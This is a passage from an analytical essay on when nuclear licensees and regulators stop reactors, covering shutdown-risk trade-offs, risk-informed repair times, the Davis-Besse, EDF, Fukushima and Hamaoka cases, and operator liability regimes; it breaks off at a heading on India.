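Technical specifications are of little use if the operators who must apply them are unreliable. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. No measurement had crossed a limit, but the plant could no longer rely on an alert operator to stop the reactor. The company replaced managers and retrained staff, and the first of the two reactors did not return to service until 1989.

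An order can therefore cover failures that no trip setting would detect. But the NRC does not always use this power. In 2001, for example, its staff drafted an order for the Davis-Besse plant but never issued it.

Every British nuclear site licence has the same standard conditions. Under condition 31, the licensee must shut down any plant, operation or process if the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, directs it to, within the time the regulator specifies. The licensee may not start up again without the regulator's consent.

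In one respect the British condition is stricter than 10 CFR 50.36, which requires authorisation to restart only after a reactor exceeds a safety limit. A British licensee needs the regulator's consent to restart after any shutdown that the regulator directed. An American shutdown order can have the same effect, but the NRC has to write the terms for restarting into each one.

### Stopping has risks of its own

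A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms continue to decay. One that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 200 just after shutdown, about 40 an hour later, and 15 after a day. Pumps have to carry this heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as their designers intended. Their cores melted because the tsunami then disabled the power supplies for cooling.

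A planned shutdown also puts demands on equipment that would otherwise have run steadily or stayed idle. This risk is normally small, but it can grow if the shutdown requires equipment that has failed.

In February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost its ability to inject water into the reactor at high pressure. The specifications required a shutdown, but the crew would have needed the same injection system to carry it out. Staff in one of the NRC's regional offices asked whether the rules might be forcing plants into a less safe condition, and the NRC's *Issue 59* records what followed.

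Analysts at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory compared the risk of shutting down a reactor with the risk of keeping it running. They considered a boiling-water reactor that had lost both of its high-pressure backup cooling systems, and assumed that an accident would begin with a loss of feedwater, the reactor's normal water supply. They estimated that a shutdown has a one-off 0.0025 chance of causing this loss. If the reactor keeps running, the chance grows with time, at an estimated 0.58 losses a year, or about 0.0016 a day.

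For a one-day repair, it was therefore safer to keep the reactor running. The calculation gave 2.2 core melts per million reactor-years for running and 3.5 for a shutdown. The figure for running rose to 3.2 for a repair of a day and a half and to 4.3 for two days, so shutting down was safer if the repair took longer than about 1.6 days. The NRC then divided the one-day figures by 30 because, according to an industry review, the study behind them had overstated the danger, but this does not affect the comparison.

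The result is even more fragile because it depends on rounding. To estimate the chance that a shutdown would interrupt the feedwater, the analysts divided 0.07 feedwater problems a year during startups and shutdowns by an assumed 12 shutdowns a year. They rounded the answer, about 0.006 problems per shutdown, up to 0.01. They then halved it twice, once to exclude problems that occur in startups and once to exclude those that do not stop the feedwater completely, which gave 0.0025. Without the rounding, the estimate would have been about 0.0015, and shutting down would have been very slightly safer even for a one-day repair.

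The NRC stressed how sensitive the result was to the assumptions, and did not use it to set new repair times. It saw a clearer case for letting a plant stay in hot shutdown instead of cooling down completely, and later approved such changes for many limiting conditions. It also recognised that shutdowns were expensive. At $300,000 a day, avoiding one day of shutdown at each of 134 plants would save the industry about $40 million. The NRC eventually treated the rest of the issue as a question of regulatory burden and stopped work on it.

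The McGuire problem is a serious objection to any rule that always requires stopping after a fault. But it applies to a narrow class of cases, in which the shutdown needs the broken equipment or is likely to cause the event that the equipment guards against. Even in the analysts' example, continuing to run had an advantage for less than two days, so the example gives little support to a licensee that wants to keep running for a month.

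### Permission to depart from the rules

10 CFR 50.36 makes an exception for a fuel reprocessing plant where shutting down after exceeding a safety limit would "further reduce the margin of safety", but it makes no such exception for reactors. Reactor licensees instead have a general emergency rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), which the NRC adopted in 1983.

Under this rule, a licensee may depart from its licence in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety, and if no action allowed by the licence that would protect the public equally well is immediately apparent. An NRC-licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. A crew at a plant like McGuire could use the rule to keep the reactor running past a deadline while others repaired the pumps. The expense of a shutdown or inconvenience to the grid operator would not justify using it.

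The licensee decides what counts as an emergency and how to respond. The NRC asked for comments on whether it should give more specific guidance, and concluded that it could not describe situations that nobody could anticipate. Leaving these decisions to the licensee is consistent with the prime responsibility principle, since an organisation that must keep a plant safe under all conditions cannot be bound to follow an instruction that would make the plant dangerous. It also places a lot of trust in the judgement of a few people under pressure.

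When there is no emergency, the licensee can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion, which lets it run past a deadline. The specification remains in force, but the NRC agrees not to act on the violation for a limited time. According to NRC guidance quoted by the Technical Specifications Task Force, full power and cold shutdown are the two safest conditions for a plant, and moving between them can add risk. The NRC may therefore grant a request if complying would disturb the plant without any benefit to health and safety.

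In an emergency, the licensee decides whether to keep a reactor running when its licence would require a shutdown. Otherwise, the regulator decides. This division is sensible because a licensee with time to call the regulator has less reason to decide alone. However, LCO 3.0.3 allows only one hour before a shutdown must begin, which is rarely enough time to make a case to the NRC.

The task force has proposed extending that hour to 24 when the problem was unplanned and the licensee assesses and manages the risk. It found that the specifications had required 52 immediate shutdowns in about 1,000 reactor-years between 2010 and 2020, or one for every 19 years that a reactor ran. Crews therefore have little practice outside the simulator, and the task force argues that time pressure makes errors more likely. It also found that licensees completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under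 LCO 3.0.3. In the other cases, the crew presumably corrected the problem before the reactor shut down.

These figures can support the opposite conclusion. If the rule so rarely leads to an immediate shutdown, it costs the industry little, and if crews fix half of the problems within the present deadlines, the deadlines may be helping. The task force also represents companies that save money whenever a reactor stays on. But its draft would always require a shutdown, without the extra day, when a plant has lost so much of its electrical distribution system that a safety function no longer works.

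### How long may a repair take?

Engineers originally set completion times such as 72 hours or seven days largely by judgement. Some licensees can now calculate them from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures at a plant would damage the core.

Suppose the model gives a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year when everything works, and 1 in 10,000 a year when a particular pump is broken. The broken pump adds the difference, 9 in 100,000 a year. If the licensee may add a probability of no more than one in a million during the repair, then

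longest repair time = allowed added probability ÷ added frequency = 0.000001 ÷ 0.00009 per year = 0.011 years,

or about four days. The allowance of one in a million is an assumption of this example. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), its guide to evaluating changes in completion times, combines risk estimates of this sort with engineering considerations.

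With the same allowance, the result varies enormously with the importance of the equipment.

| Core-damage frequency during the repair | Longest repair time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 a year | 37 days |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 9 hours |

Calculating the time is attractive mainly because a fixed period of seven days would be needlessly short for the first item and far too long for the last.

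Under the NRC's model specifications, a licensee with an approved programme can extend the fixed completion time to a calculated one of up to 30 days. It must recalculate the limit when the plant's condition changes. If it plans to take a second pump out of service, it must recalculate first. If the second pump fails unexpectedly, it has 12 hours to recalculate, or the ordinary completion time if that is shorter. If the new limit has already passed, the licensee must begin the shutdown steps.

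The calculation depends heavily on the model. If the broken pump had really raised the frequency to 1 in 5,000 a year, the same four days would have added about two in a million, twice the allowance. Ten repairs in a year, each using its full allowance, would together add 1 in 100,000, as much as the plant's entire risk when nothing is broken.

The allowance also caps the risk of running on without comparing it to the risk of stopping. Suppose that shutting down with the broken pump carried a one in two million chance of core damage. Running on would then be safer only if the repair took less than two days, although the licensee could take four. If shutting down carried a one in 500,000 chance, running on would be safer for up to eight days, and the four-day limit would force the reactor to stop too early. A fuller calculation would include both risks, but Issue 59 showed how hard it is to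 estimate the risk of shutting down.

The licensee runs the model and gains from a longer repair time, so someone else has to check the assumptions. American policy is moving towards more reliance on such calculations. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would let licensees use numerical risk results to show that a plant change increases risk only minimally. Showing this is part of the test for making the change without prior approval. The NRC's list of major provisions includes no change to the shutdown duties in 10 CFR 50.36. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

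## What have licensees done when stopping was expensive?

Licence conditions work best when an instrument or a scheduled test shows that something is wrong. Licensees have also faced dangers that no trip setting covered and that had not started a repair deadline, and had to weigh their income against a risk they could not measure well. In Ohio in 2001, FirstEnergy persuaded the NRC to let a reactor run seven weeks past the date for a safety inspection. In France, EDF began shutting down reactors in late 2021 without waiting for an order, although electricity was already expensive. In Japan, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) kept running its Fukushima Daiichi plant after calculating that a tsunami could flood it. Two months after the accident there, a different company closed a plant because the prime minister asked it to.

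### Davis-Besse and the inspection deadline

FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant, on the shore of Lake Erie, has one pressurised-water reactor. The reactor's lid, or vessel head, was a steel cap six inches thick with sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passing through it, most of them for the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks and stays wet.

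In spring 2001, the licensee of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several of its reactor-lid nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle off, and the pressure inside the reactor would then shoot it out, leaving a hole through which coolant could escape. That August, the NRC asked the licensees of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which required shutting down, or explain why they could safely wait.

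GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the fullest account of what followed. All but two licensees of highly susceptible reactors planned to meet the date. One asked for about two more weeks, which the NRC allowed because that reactor had already been shut down for a month in the autumn. The other, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until 31 March 2002, when its reactor was due to shut down for refuelling anyway.

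FirstEnergy waited at least partly to save money. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company admitted that in the autumn of 2001 its staff had compared starting an outage for inspection and refuelling in January with starting it in late March. The January outage would take 45 days instead of 34 and would cost more, mainly because the company would have to buy replacement electricity. During a routine 42-day outage in 2000, replacement power cost the company about $23 million, or roughly $550,000 a day. At that rate, the 11 extra days would have cost about $6 million, although January prices may have been different.

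There had been signs of a leak for years. Before 1998, the staff seldom had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they did so 28 times. The filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained particles of rust. During the 2000 refuelling, FirstEnergy photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid itself. The company made cleaning the coolers routine. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, it had also put off a modification that would have let its staff inspect the lid properly.

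The NRC knew about most of these signs but did not see what they meant. It inspected Davis-Besse less closely because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. A company official said he had shown the photographs to an NRC resident inspector, who did not remember them and said he would not have thought them significant. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004), by the NRC's Inspector General, noted that the agency had since acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its work during that outage.

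### A rule that needed proof

Davis-Besse's technical specifications allowed no leak through the boundary that holds the coolant, and gave the licensee 36 hours to shut down if it found one. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But nobody had seen a leak there, and the NRC decided that it could not enforce the rule without direct proof, which it could get only by shutting down the reactor and looking. The licensee had not done that inspection, so the 36-hour period never began.

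The NRC's staff therefore drafted a shutdown order on a different ground, that a hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so they used the guidance for licence changes, which lists five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that the plant met only one of the five, and later that it probably did not meet that one either.

At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could offer anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002, to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature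 would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. NRC staff valued the assigned operator, but learned after the decision that FirstEnergy meant to give the task to someone who already had other duties.

The NRC also made a risk estimate. It put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year. It took from FirstEnergy the chance that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Together these gave

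0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year,

or about 1 in 18,500. That roughly doubled the plant's ordinary risk of core damage, which was between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,000 a year. For the seven weeks alone, the NRC arrived at about 5 in a million, although scaling the annual figure by 7/52 gives about 7 in a million.

According to GAO, the NRC's guidance would normally rule out a licence change that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and suggested a ceiling of 0.5 in a million for temporarily relaxing the specifications. The risk over the seven weeks was ten times that ceiling. NRC officials replied that they had allowed much higher temporary risks at other plants. In a May letter, the NRC (2004) said it was factually incorrect to claim that its estimate exceeded the levels it generally accepted. This dispute matters less than the fact that both sides left out the risk that acid might be eating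 the lid, because the calculation covered only the risk that nozzles might snap.

### Did the cost decide it?

The Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the extension was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC appeared to have set itself an unreasonable standard by asking for absolute proof of danger, when the law requires only that it lack reasonable assurance of public safety.

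In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for a unanimous commission that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures. He wrote that the NRC considers a licensee's costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern. The bulletin had always allowed licensees to justify a later date. When FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles, the cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted.

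GAO found nothing in the NRC's files to support or refute the finding about cost, because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. GAO did find that the agreement among the experts was narrower than it sounds. Managers asked the staff whether they were concerned about running until February. Some were, but none claimed that a nozzle was likely to break off by then. One official had favoured the shutdown order because he thought the data were too poor to show that the risk was low.

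This official and his managers may have agreed on all the facts but disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Poor data make it easier to keep a reactor running if somebody must show that it is dangerous, and harder if the licensee must show that it is safe. The NRC's rules put the burden on the licensee, but by the end of November its managers were in effect asking their own staff to prove the danger. An AI developer that has not tested a model for a dangerous ability would likewise benefit if others had to prove the danger.

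### The cavity and the penalties

FirstEnergy shut down the reactor on 16 February 2002. On 7 March, after removing about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid, its staff found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid had dissolved the full six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and its backup systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

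In 2004 the NRC estimated, with large uncertainties, that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. On the shorter estimate, it would have failed in mid-April, about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy had first requested. The NRC never issued the order it drafted, but the draft brought the shutdown forward by 43 days and so may have done some good. Meserve was right that the staff had judged the cracks correctly and did not know about the corrosion. But the NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and France had dealt with such corrosion during the 1990s.

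The reactor stayed off until March 2004. By then the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity and $47 million for a new lid. The acid had been corroding the old lid for at least four years, so the company would have found a cavity in December too. The $640 million is therefore not the cost of waiting seven weeks and should not be compared with the $6 million or so. The expensive decisions came earlier, above all the decision in 2000 to restart the reactor with the cleaning unfinished because the schedule left no time for it.

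FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. Its employees told the agency that they had inspected the entire lid in 1996, but an engineer's own videotape showed that the openings were too small for that. They wrote that they had cleaned the lid in 2000, although the engineer responsible knew that substantial deposits remained. The company also submitted a risk assessment that relied on the 1996 inspection. The engineer who had failed to complete that inspection had assured the assessment's author that it was complete.

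In April 2005, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, which the NRC (2006) called the largest fine in its history. In January 2006, the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, including $4.35 million for community projects. Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that, under the terms, the company could not pass either sum on to its customers. Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. A judge sentenced one of them, David Geisen, to four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

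In the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), an official said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspections. A penalty of that size only takes back the profit, so a company that expects to get away with such a delay even occasionally would still gain from trying. The prosecutions of individuals probably deter more, since an engineer who signs a false letter gets none of the revenue.

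### EDF stops its newest reactors

EDF runs all of France's power reactors, and in 2021 the French state owned about 84% of it. That autumn, EDF engineers found signs of cracks in pipes at the Civaux 1 reactor during the inspection that each French reactor undergoes every ten years. The pipes are part of the safety injection system, which would deliver cooling water in an accident. EDF cut out sections, examined them in a laboratory and found stress corrosion, in which mechanical strain and chemical surroundings together cause a metal to crack.

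In October, EDF informed the French regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). EDF checked Civaux 2 and found similar damage. On 15 December 2021, it announced that it would also shut down the two reactors at Chooz, which have the same design, as a precaution, although it had not yet found a crack there. The four reactors were its newest and most powerful operating reactors, and winter was beginning.

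In January 2022, EDF found the same defect at Penly 1, a reactor of an older design, and extended the search. By May, 12 reactors were shut down for stress corrosion checks or repairs. At the end of August, 32 of France's 56 reactors were shut down, many of them for ordinary maintenance that the pandemic had delayed.

According to EDF's results, its French reactors generated 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 and 279 in 2022, a fall of 23%. In September 2022 the company estimated that the lost output would reduce that year's operating earnings by about €29 billion, or some €350 for each megawatt-hour lost. It reported a net loss of €17.9 billion for the year. The decision to stop for stress corrosion accounts for only part of these losses. The figures also include the effects of delayed maintenance, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made replacement electricity extremely expensive. Even a quarter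 of the €29 billion would be about ten times what Davis-Besse cost FirstEnergy.

EDF shut down the reactors on its own initiative, without an order from ASN. ASN reviewed EDF's inspection methods and repairs, and in July 2022 it accepted a programme that concentrated on the 16 reactors most likely to be affected. Early in 2023, EDF found a crack 23 millimetres deep in a 27-millimetre-thick pipe wall at Penly 1, beside a weld that builders had repaired during construction. EDF had not regarded that pipe as prone to stress corrosion. ASN told EDF to revise its programme, and EDF brought forward its checks of other repaired welds.

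### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

TEPCO had designed the defences at Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of about six metres. In 2002, a government panel of earthquake scientists concluded that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied that conclusion to the plant and calculated that water could reach a height of 15.7 metres. The first four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

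That July, a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before the company acted on the result. TEPCO built no new sea wall and did not stop the reactors. It reported the figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011. The earthquake struck four days later, and the tsunami reached roughly the height the engineers had calculated.

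In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and found that the regulator served the industry it was supposed to control. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and when its officials considered a new rule, they asked what the operators wanted. Another public body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators that they need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification for this.

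The Diet commission also found that TEPCO and the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. The agency knew that TEPCO had taken no measures but gave it no specific instructions. TEPCO had resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Admitting that the plant needed a higher wall would have raised the question of why it was safe to run without one.

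In TEPCO's defence, scientists disagreed about the 2002 assessment, and an operator cannot close a plant for every alarming calculation. The Tokyo District Court accepted much of this in 2019, when it acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence. It was not clear that the company could have finished any sea wall by March 2011, so the court considered whether the executives had been obliged to stop the reactors, and held that the evidence was not reliable enough to require it. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another surviving executive in March 2025. But the executives could have told the regulator in 2008, which would have cost far less than a shutdown.

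### The order to stop the seawater

During the accident, TEPCO executives and plant staff also disagreed about who was in charge. On the evening of 12 March 2011, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, began pumping seawater into the first reactor because the fresh water had run out. Seawater would ruin the reactor, but the core was already melting. About 20 minutes later Ichiro Takekuro, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office, phoned and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Officials there were discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction.

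TEPCO's head office told Yoshida to comply. He quietly told a colleague to ignore the order, then announced over the video link that he was stopping. The pumps kept running, and TEPCO's management learned of this only in May.

Yoshida was right to keep injecting water, and his deception probably prevented further harm. But it is a poor model for an emergency, because the next manager to disobey in secret may be wrong. The Japanese licensee had prime responsibility throughout, but its head office let politicians decide, and the person who could see the instruments had to pretend to obey. American licensees have a better arrangement. Under the emergency rule described above, a senior operator may approve a departure from the licence on the spot.

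### Hamaoka: a request without legal force

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on the Pacific coast southwest of Tokyo, above a fault zone where government scientists then estimated an 87% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 within 30 years. On 6 May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the company to stop all the plant's reactors until the plant was better protected against a tsunami. He acknowledged that he had no legal power to order this. The regulator had just accepted the emergency measures at Japan's plants, including Hamaoka, so there was no violation to act on.

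Chubu's board met the next day and could not agree. It accepted on 9 May, after seeking government assurances about financial support and permission to restart. The company expected to spend about ¥250 billion more on fuel that financial year and ended it with a net loss of about ¥92 billion. The two running reactors stopped on 13 and 14 May. None of the plant's reactors has generated electricity since.

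Chubu could legally have refused, but two months after Fukushima it could hardly have explained a refusal to its neighbours. Kan's request shows that a government can get a licensee to stop without an order when public alarm is high enough. It also set an awkward precedent, because the condition for restarting was a political promise rather than a licence term, and no court or regulator could say when the company had met it. In 2012, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which can order a plant to stop if it does not meet current standards, including those adopted after the plant was built.

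### Two tests in January 2026

Chubu had applied to the NRA to restart two of the Hamaoka reactors. In January 2026 it disclosed that its staff may have deliberately understated the ground motion that the plant would have to withstand. Chubu had told the NRA that it simulated an earthquake 20 times and used the result closest to the average, but its staff had chosen the results in other ways. The NRA had begun asking questions the previous year after a tip from outside, and it suspended its review of the two reactors.

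The licensee at Hamaoka stopped its reactors when the prime minister asked, but it gave the regulator false data when it wanted to restart them. No reactor was running, so the false data put nobody in immediate danger. But a regulator deciding on a restart depends on what the licensee tells it, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse, and a company that has paid for an idle plant for 15 years has a strong motive to pass the regulator's review.

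TEPCO faced a smaller test the same month. On 21 January it started a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which had been idle since 2012. It was the company's first restart since the Fukushima accident. Within hours an alarm sounded while operators were withdrawing the control rods, and TEPCO shut the reactor down to investigate. It restarted the reactor on 9 February. TEPCO has estimated that running one reactor improves its finances by about ¥100 billion a year, so the delay was costly but bearable, and continuing would have been a greater commercial risk under such close public scrutiny.

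### Why did they decide differently?

The table lists four possible explanations. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is an international body through which operators review each other's plants.

| | Davis-Besse, 2001 | EDF, 2021–22 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2008–11 | Hamaoka, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Investors | Mostly the state | Investors | Investors |
| Evidence of danger | Cracks at similar reactors | Cracks in its own pipes | A disputed calculation | An earthquake forecast and a recent disaster |
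| Regulator | Drafted an order | Independent, had ordered shutdowns before | Captured | Captured, but the prime minister intervened |
| Peer review | INPO and WANO | WANO | WANO | WANO |
| Decision | Ran seven weeks past the deadline | Stopped | Kept running | Stopped on request |

State ownership does not by itself explain EDF's caution. The state could cover EDF's losses, and bought out the remaining shareholders in 2023, but it also had to keep the country supplied. In September 2022 its energy minister announced that EDF had undertaken to restart every reactor by the end of the winter. Public owners have also tolerated unsafe plants. The Nebraska Public Power District owned the Cooper plant, where some problems dated from the first start-up in 1974. According to the GAO findings reproduced in Lochbaum's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* (2013), the plant's managers were still tolerating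 these problems in 1994, when safety failures led them to shut it down for nine months.

The clarity of the defect explains more. EDF had cracked metal in a laboratory, whereas FirstEnergy and TEPCO could each claim that the danger was unproven. Managers find it much harder to dispute a physical crack than a calculation. But FirstEnergy's evidence was unclear largely because it had spent years not looking, and EDF's was clear because it had carried out a thorough scheduled inspection. The decision to inspect may therefore be the important one, and a licensee makes it before knowing what stopping will cost.

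Nozzle cracks, the defect at Davis-Besse, allow a rough comparison of the three countries. According to GAO, France required inspections with the insulation removed at every refuelling, and more often where there were signs of cracking. The inspections became so expensive that it was cheaper to replace the lids. Japan replaced the most susceptible lids before anyone had found a crack in them. The United States regarded the cracks as a minor concern and required neither such inspections nor replacement. So Japanese licensees could act on a danger they had not yet seen, at least when they could fix it by replacing a part during a planned outage. Building a sea wall would have taken longer, been more public and been harder to reconcile with running the plant in the meantime.

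A regulator's readiness to order a shutdown also seems to matter. In 2017, ASN made EDF stop all four reactors at Tricastin because an earthquake might have breached a canal embankment beside the plant, so four years later EDF could expect an order if it hesitated. By 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, Peach Bottom in 1987. Yet FirstEnergy gave up six weeks, almost half of the delay it wanted, within a day of hearing that an order was ready. The head of the NRC's reactor office told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the order, which would make the threat a bluff, although Meserve reported that no senior colleague remembered him expressing such doubts.

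### Pressure from other operators

The American nuclear industry founded INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the chief executives of the other companies. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators *Hostages of Each Other* in his 1994 book on INPO, because one company's accident could close everyone's plants. That risk gives them a motive, which a regulator lacks, to discipline a careless member, and their engineers know what to look for.

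INPO cannot order a reactor to stop, and its record at Peach Bottom suggests that it needs a regulator that can. Rees recounts that INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the NRC ordered the reactors to stop in 1987, INPO's president wrote to the company's board that the managers were still failing to deal with the causes of the plant's problems. This intervention brought about a change in management, and the chief executive soon left. At Davis-Besse, INPO's reviews did not prevent at least four years of corrosion.

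Peer pressure cannot explain why EDF stopped and TEPCO did not, since both belonged to WANO. It also cannot explain why FirstEnergy did not agree to inspect by the deadline in 2001, when nearly all the other American licensees with susceptible reactors did. They had the same regulator, the same industry institute and the same bulletin. Some of the others had an outage planned for that autumn, so an inspection cost them little, while FirstEnergy's was planned for three months after the deadline. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that licensees are less willing to stop when stopping costs more, which fits every licensee in the table except EDF and Chubu.

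### What three chosen cases leave out

Three countries are too few to separate four explanations. EDF had clear evidence, a strong regulator and state backing all at once, and we can't tell from the French case which of them it could have done without. The cases are also famous, and people remember a shutdown decision when it ends in a disaster, a scandal or an enormous bill. When a licensee finds a doubtful valve and shuts the reactor down the same day, no commission of inquiry follows, so the decision is easily overlooked.

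The investigators also knew how each case had turned out. If the reactor lid at Davis-Besse had been sound, the same seven-week delay would look like sensible flexibility. Operators who set aside a frightening estimate and were right may well outnumber those who, like TEPCO, were wrong, but nobody has counted them.

A voluntary shutdown is a poor example of prime responsibility at work when it comes long after it should have, as it did at Salem. Lochbaum reproduces GAO's 1997 findings on Salem, Millstone and Cooper, three American plants that their licensees shut down before the NRC forced them to make repairs. At Salem, the NRC listed 43 deficiencies that the licensee had to correct before restarting. All but five had been present while the reactors were running, and two had persisted for six or seven years.

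A fairer test would start from the warnings licensees received rather than from the outcomes. The NRC sent its 2001 bulletin to the licensees of all 69 American pressurised-water reactors, and 12 of the reactors already had cracks or were highly likely to. For each of the 12, a researcher could compare what the licensee had planned for that autumn, what an early outage would have cost, and when the reactor stopped.

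## Does making the operator pay for accidents make it stop sooner?

Licensees seem less willing to stop a reactor when stopping costs more. Making accidents cost them more as well might counter this. An operator that has to compensate everyone it harms has a financial reason to shut down a reactor that may be unsafe, even when no rule requires it.

Nuclear law does make the operator pay compensation for accidents, but the liability rules that require this are separate from the operator's prime responsibility for safety, which requires it to act to prevent them. An operator must pay for an accident even if it did everything right, and it has failed in its responsibility if it ignores every warning, even if no accident follows. The governments that wrote the liability rules mainly wanted to compensate victims and encourage companies to build reactors, so the rules do not necessarily make operators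 more careful.

### The operator pays, whoever was at fault

Two treaties from the early 1960s set the pattern for many national laws. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) gives the amended text of one, with an official commentary. Victims have to prove that a nuclear incident at the installation caused their damage, but not that anyone was negligent, because negligence is hard to establish in such a complex technology. They can claim only from the operator or, where national law allows, its insurer. Under this rule, called liability channelling, nobody else is liable, not even a manufacturer whose defective valve caused the accident. The other treaty, the IAEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, also makes the operator liable without proof of fault.

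Under the Paris Convention, a public authority designates the operator, normally the licence holder, and the courts must accept its choice. The operator can recover what it pays only from an individual who intended to cause the damage, or where a contract expressly allows it. If stolen nuclear material causes an accident, the operator it was stolen from normally has to pay.

In return, each state can limit the operator's liability, but to no less than €700 million per accident, or €70 million for low-risk installations. The operator must have insurance or other financial security. Above the limit, the state acts as insurer of last resort, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*.

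The commentary gives two main reasons for channelling, neither of which is about making reactors safer. If victims could sue suppliers, each supplier would have to insure itself against the same accident and would struggle to find cover. Channelling leaves all the available insurance for the operator. It also spares victims years of litigation over who was at fault.

Suppliers wanted channelling because, without it, an accident at a plant they did not run could bankrupt them, even if they had earned only a modest sum from selling it pumps.

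### One insurance system in the United States

The American law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, has a similar effect, though suppliers remain legally liable. A court can still find a pump manufacturer at fault, but the insurance system that covers the operator also covers the manufacturer. Lawyers call this economic channelling, as opposed to the legal channelling of the treaties.

The NRC gives the current layers of cover for a single accident:

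| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | The licensee's insurers | $500 million |
| $158.021 million for each of 95 reactors | All licensees, after the accident | $15.012 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | All licensees, if a court expects claims to exceed the other layers | $0.751 billion |
| Total | | $16.263 billion |

This total is also the limit on liability, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives a total of $15.5 billion, which excludes the surcharge.

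Because the industry shares the cost of an accident, a company with one reactor would put up to about $166 million towards it, whether it happened at the company's own plant or at anyone else's. This gives every company another reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, but adds little to its reasons to worry about its own plant in particular.

### India's experiment with supplier liability

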